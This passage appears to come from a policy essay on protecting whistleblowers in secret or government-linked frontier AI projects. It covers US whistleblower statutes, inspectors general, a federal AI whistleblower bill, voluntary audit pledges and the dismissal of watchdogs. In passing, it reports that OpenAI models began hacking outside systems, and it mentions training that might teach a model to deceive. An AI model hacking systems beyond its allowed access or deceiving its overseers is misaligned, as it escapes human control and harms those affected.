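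The three safety researchers addressed their open letter partly to that committee, but only after OpenAI had dismissed them. Under an NRC-style process, a researcher still at the company could have filed a disagreement about monitoring the new model and named one of the people who would review the disagreement. The process would have kept a record of any safety concern separate from the case against the three, though it would not have settled whether they had mishandled information.

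## Outside watchdogs and legal protection for people with secrets

A secret project's leaders can usually influence the people who run its dissent channel, so employees also need somewhere outside the project to take a warning. Government employees who do this have some legal protections that private employees lack. Companies can generally dismiss engineers in California at any time, for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Most federal civil servants who have completed a trial period can lose their jobs only for a stated cause, and they can appeal. They also have some protection under the First Amendment, which does not restrict private employers. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for a teacher whose school board had dismissed him for criticising it in a newspaper. The court later excluded speech that is part of an employee's official duties, so the First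 Amendment would not protect a safety tester's own test report.

The government also employs watchdogs who can lawfully read secrets. Under a 1978 law, inspectors general can see their agency's records, subpoena information and take complaints from staff. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported on the FBI's secret applications to wiretap a former Trump campaign adviser. His staff read the classified files and found 17 significant errors and omissions, and the FBI changed its procedures. No one in a comparable position can enter a private AI laboratory and read its files.

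### Who has protection

The law that protects a researcher depends on who employs them and, in some cases, on which customer's work they were doing when they learned of the danger.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civil servants. Their agency may not punish them for revealing what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, other serious wrongdoing or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". If the information is unclassified and no statute forbids its release, they can tell anyone, including a journalist. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that his agency was cancelling overnight missions during a hijacking alert. The agency fired him for revealing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two in his favour, because the agency's regulations forbade the disclosure but no statute did.

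Unlike private AI staff, staff on a government AI project would have a federal right to warn the press. But Congress could easily take that right away by writing a ban on releasing technical information into the law that sets up the project.

The act does not cover the FBI, the CIA, the NSA or the other main intelligence agencies. The president can also exclude any unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but must do so before the employee is punished. That description would be hard to apply to a whole AI project, but easier to apply to a unit that tested models for use in spying.

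Employees of ordinary federal contractors have similar protection under 41 U.S.C. 4712, and a nearly identical law covers employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors. The laws protect reports to members of Congress, inspectors general, GAO (Congress's audit office), the officials who manage the contract, law enforcement, or people in the company who can deal with the problem, but not to the press. An inspector general investigates complaints of retaliation, and the head of the agency decides them. An employee who loses, or who has waited 210 days for a decision, can sue the company and ask for a jury.

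These contractor laws may already help AI staff more than people assume. They list five kinds of wrongdoing, four of which must relate to a federal contract or federal money. The fifth, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, has no such condition. Read literally, the law would protect an engineer at a company with a Pentagon contract who reported a dangerous consumer chatbot, even if the chatbot had nothing to do with that contract, though a judge might read it more narrowly. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) are less hopeful about existing law. They think it is unclear whether an employee who had warned the government about OpenAI's system before it reached Hugging Face would have had any protection.

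The contractor laws do not protect employees of an intelligence agency's contractor when they disclose information about the agency's activities or information they discovered while working for it. Intelligence staff and contractors rely instead on the 2014 law that also bans retaliation through security clearances. It protects reports to agency leaders, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, but leaves enforcement to the president instead of the courts.

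| Worker | Main protection | Who may hear classified information | Who decides a complaint of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant outside the intelligence agencies | Whistleblower Protection Act | Inspectors general, the Office of Special Counsel and, within limits, Congress | The Merit Systems Protection Board, then an appeals court |
| Employee of an ordinary federal contractor | 41 U.S.C. 4712 or its defence equivalent | Officials and committees with authority to receive it | The head of the agency, then a federal court |
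| Employee or contractor of an intelligence agency | The 2014 law and a presidential directive | Agency leaders, inspectors general and the intelligence committees | The agency, then a panel of inspectors general |
| Employee of a company with no federal work | Mostly state law | Nobody, since the employee should have none | Mostly state officials and courts |

Under the public-private partnership that Harris and Harris propose, most researchers would be in the second row. They would still have access to a jury but not the civil servant's right to speak to the press. It would be hard to tell which work counts as intelligence work, because one general-purpose model can serve both a hospital and the NSA. Two engineers who notice the same fault in the same model could have different rights if one of them noticed it while helping the NSA.

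Intelligence staff who want to tell Congress a secret also have to follow a 1998 law. They file an "urgent concern" with an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The law's definition excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", so an engineer's report that managers had hidden a failed test would probably qualify, but a report arguing that the project should slow down might not.

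### What counts as a danger

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" appears in most of these laws. Courts defined it largely through the case of Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who told the Washington Post in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. Her agency fired her. In 2008 a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. It added that a danger should not count if it could cause harm only in speculative or improbable conditions. Chambers won her job back in 2011, more than six years after her dismissal.

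A warning about frontier AI may do well on severity but badly on the other two factors. Suppose a researcher thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would kill 100,000 people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, far more than anyone feared from understaffed parks. But a judge could still call a 1% chance improbable, and the project could find respected experts who put it at almost zero.

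Employees need only a reasonable belief that the danger is real, not proof. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The standard is also much lower than the catastrophic risk standard in California's SB 53. However, employees must reasonably believe that the danger is already substantial and specific, which is difficult if nobody knows whether it is.

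Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to extend protection to anyone with a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely. A researcher would no longer have to show that the model was probably dangerous, only that it was reasonable to think someone should investigate it. A worrying but ambiguous test result would usually be enough.

Critics can fairly say that the proposal is too broad. Someone who believes that all frontier development is reckless could argue that almost any disclosure lowers the risk. They might even sincerely think that giving a rival state a safety technique, or a whole model, would make the world safer. Courts would have to decide whether that belief was reasonable, which would draw judges into arguments about strategy towards China.

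This objection depends mostly on who receives the disclosure. If a researcher takes a weak concern to an inspector general with a secure computer system and turns out to be wrong, an investigator loses a few hours. If one in ten of a project's 2,000 staff filed such a concern every year, the office would receive about four a week. Applying a wide standard to disclosures made to authorised recipients, and the existing standard to disclosures to anyone else, would keep most of the benefit. It would not help a researcher whose concern reached the right office but was not acted on.

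The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect complaints about lawful policy choices unless the employee reasonably believes the complaint reveals one of the problems the Act lists. A decision to train a much larger model before the safety team is ready could be both a lawful policy choice and a grave danger, and the employee would have to persuade a judge of the danger.

It is also uncertain whether the act covers someone who files an objection through an official dissent channel. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against civil servants, has called the question "untested", according to a Project On Government Oversight report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse. That group recommends that Congress amend the act to name dissent channels, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the same change for contractors. Until then, a researcher who used a dissent channel might have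 less certain protection than one who went straight to an inspector general.

### A federal bill for AI staff

The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on May 15, 2025, would close part of the gap for private companies. It protects people who report either of two things:

- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI;
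- an "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

LawAI considers the protection for people who report dangers that break no law the most important part of the bill. The bill's first category would have covered Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaint about weak security at OpenAI if he had taken it to a regulator or to someone at the company who could act on it.

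The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, who could report to regulators, the attorney general, law enforcement, any member of Congress, their supervisors, or others at the company with power to act. It does not list journalists or independent evaluators such as METR as recipients. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, backs the bill but notes that it covers only employees and contractors.

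Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. They could get their job back and receive double back pay with interest, plus damages. Companies could not use contracts to waive these rights or require private arbitration first. Congress has passed similar laws for other industries, starting with nuclear energy in 1978, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

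The bill would be much less useful in a secret project. It protects only a "lawful act" and has no clause on classified information, so an employee who disclosed a secret to someone not authorised to receive it would have no protection, however serious the danger. It also has no procedure for Labor Department officials to read classified evidence. It defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce, and courts normally assume the word excludes the federal government unless Congress specifies otherwise. The bill would therefore probably protect contractors' staff on a national AI project but not the government's own employees.

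The bill has made slow progress despite having sponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee responsible for considering the bill to support it. A year after Grassley introduced it, BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, still listed its referral to that committee as the last action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

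The defence bill seems not to have become law by mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, still cited it by its Senate bill number. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### Who could hear a secret warning

Protection from retaliation does little good unless someone can receive the warning, understand it and act on it. The table compares the main candidates for that role.

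| Recipient | Access to secrets | Technical skill | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special inspector general for AI | Wide, though officials may be able to block some inquiries | Would have to recruit it | The president can dismiss them | Can subpoena and report, but not halt work |
| Cleared committee staff | Depends partly on what the project tells Congress | Mostly limited | Strong, since they work for another branch | Can prompt hearings, subpoenas and budget cuts |
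| Board created by Congress | As wide as an on-site contractor's, in Hastings-Woodhouse's design | High, if enough experts are available | Depends on the rules for removal | Could block training or internal use |
| Government AI evaluators | Good for the models they test | High | Weak | None of their own |
| Outside auditors | Whatever the company allows and, for classified work, the government | Varies by firm | The company normally picks and pays them | Can report, but not halt work |

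Congress has created special inspectors general for single programmes, including the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank rescue of 2008. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests one for AI, because existing inspectors general and GAO probably lack the expertise to test a project's safety methods. The office would need firm rights of access and staff who know both auditing and AI, who are rare. It could not do its job if the project's leaders could stop its inquiries. The defence secretary can stop the department's own inspector general from pursuing an inquiry that involves intelligence or other sensitive matters, although Congress must then receive an explanation.

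Congressional committee staff are harder for a president to control because no executive official can dismiss them. Senate Intelligence Committee staff read more than six million pages of CIA records for a study of the agency's torture of prisoners. The CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the staff's files, but the staff still finished the study, and the committee published a long summary in 2014.

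Unlike anyone else in the table, members of Congress have constitutional protection from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. But a project could be secret from most of Congress, because the defence secretary can waive the normal reports on the most sensitive programmes and tell only the leaders of the main defence committees, orally. Very few committee staff could judge whether a training method was teaching a model to deceive, so Congress would have to hire specialists and get them clearances before a dispute arose.

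The board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design is the only recipient that could refuse permission to train a model. To find members, the project might copy the nuclear weapons safety board, for which the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. But distinguished machine learning researchers may not be experts on catastrophic risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in that field.

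Government evaluators probably understand frontier models better than any other officials, but they depend on the administration, which has reportedly told them to stop publishing their findings. The Commerce Department's testing centre is also not a regulator, so it is unclear whether the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect an engineer who warned it. The centre's own staff are civil servants covered by the Whistleblower Protection Act and could take a suppressed result to an inspector general, so for some dangers they may be better placed to blow the whistle than to receive a warning.

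### The accord's auditors and Illinois's audits

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

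*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies set in December. By the end of that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

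An outside auditor who asks questions could be very useful to a worried employee, who would not have to start the conversation. But employees may not be able to answer freely. None of the five dated commitments covers what staff may tell an auditor or whether managers may sit in, and the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR gives employees reason to be careful. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not help, because a hired auditor may not count as somebody "working for the employer". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower protections and safe harbours, which shield good-faith outside evaluators from legal action. Staff who talk to those evaluators need similar protection.

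Auditors also depend on the client that pays them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year after years of false accounts. Congress responded by creating a body to inspect auditors and barring them from selling many other services to companies they audit. The accord's commitments with set dates include neither safeguard. If the audited work is classified, the government will also decide which auditors may see it, even when the audit concerns the government's own use of the model.

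The internal safety teams will know more than the auditors but be less independent. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives could also dismiss a new team's warnings unless the team can take them directly to the board committee or the auditor.

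According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, which must have one every year from 2028. A legal requirement is firmer than a voluntary pledge, but state auditors have no right to see federal secrets, so Illinois would learn little from the audits about a company's classified work and probably nothing about a national AI project.

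Congress might also replace or suspend the state rules. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A separate House bill proposes federal audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). One advantage of federal audits for staff with secrets is that Congress could require the government to give the auditors security clearances.

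### Watchdogs who lose their jobs

Critics of this approach argue that a president can dismiss the watchdogs. President Trump did so on January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, when he dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. They included the inspectors general of the Defense Department, which Aschenbrenner pictures at the centre of a national AI project, and the Energy Department, which Harris and Harris picture in that role. Trump gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the detailed reasons for each dismissal that federal law required.

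Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she did not give them their jobs back. She reasoned that the president could send Congress the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

The bodies that protect whistleblowers were weakened too. In February 2025 Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel, who dropped his legal challenge after an appeals court let the dismissal take effect. Trump also removed a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board. For about six months afterward, the board had too few members to rule on appeals from civil servants, who still had all their rights on paper. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the president's power to remove the board's members without cause.

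An obvious remedy is to let a president dismiss an AI inspector general only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect of duty, but the courts might not accept it. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such a rule protecting the head of a consumer finance agency, and in 2025 it let Trump remove members of several commissions despite similar rules while their cases continued. An inspector general has a better argument than those officials, because the job is to investigate and report, not to make policy. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Court upheld such protection for a prosecutor with a limited task, but the current justices could well find that precedent inapplicable or overrule it.

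Putting the watchdog in Congress would avoid the problem. The head of GAO serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove them. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, which would almost certainly include ordering a federal project to stop training. Congress might therefore struggle to create a single watchdog that can halt the work and that the president cannot dismiss. It could instead create a board with the power to stop training and a technical team at GAO with a right to see everything the board sees. If a president then removed the board, the team could still tell Congress what the board had been worried about. GAO would need a stronger right to intelligence records than it has now, because it cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence.

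Direct access to Congress would help with another weakness, which is that complaints go through the head of the agency. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back on the advice of Justice Department lawyers. The congressional intelligence committees received it 44 days after it was filed, though the law allows at most 21. They knew about it only because Atkinson had told them it existed. Trump dismissed him the following April.

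Secrecy can delay a complaint for months even if no one openly refuses to pass it on. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had not reached Congress after eight months, partly because officials could not agree how to share such sensitive material. Her office called the complaint baseless. An AI project could avoid such disputes by naming in advance the cleared staff who will receive complaints, giving them a secure system, and sending each complaint to them and the inspector general at the same time.

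Leaders can also leave a watchdog in place and ignore its findings. The special inspector general for Afghanistan reported for years that American spending was failing to build a working Afghan state, and the spending continued until the government in Kabul fell in 2021. In 2017 American commanders classified or restricted figures on Afghan forces that the office had long published, which made its warnings easier to ignore.

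The treatment of Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, is more discouraging for an AI researcher. In 2002 three retired NSA officials and a former congressional aide complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about waste in a secret surveillance programme, and Drake supplied evidence. The inspector general's report supported much of the complaint. In 2007 FBI agents looking for the source of a newspaper story about a different programme searched the homes of all five. Prosecutors investigated Drake's contacts with a reporter and later charged him under the Espionage Act over material he had kept at home. Their case collapsed in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

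A project could make warnings harder to ignore by requiring its director to answer each serious finding in writing within a few days, with a copy to the cleared committee staff. The disputed work would stop until the answer arrived. The director could still reject the finding, but before the model was trained, the reasons would be on record in an office the director did not control. Drake's case calls for a separate rule barring leak investigators from using a lawful complaint as a list of suspects.
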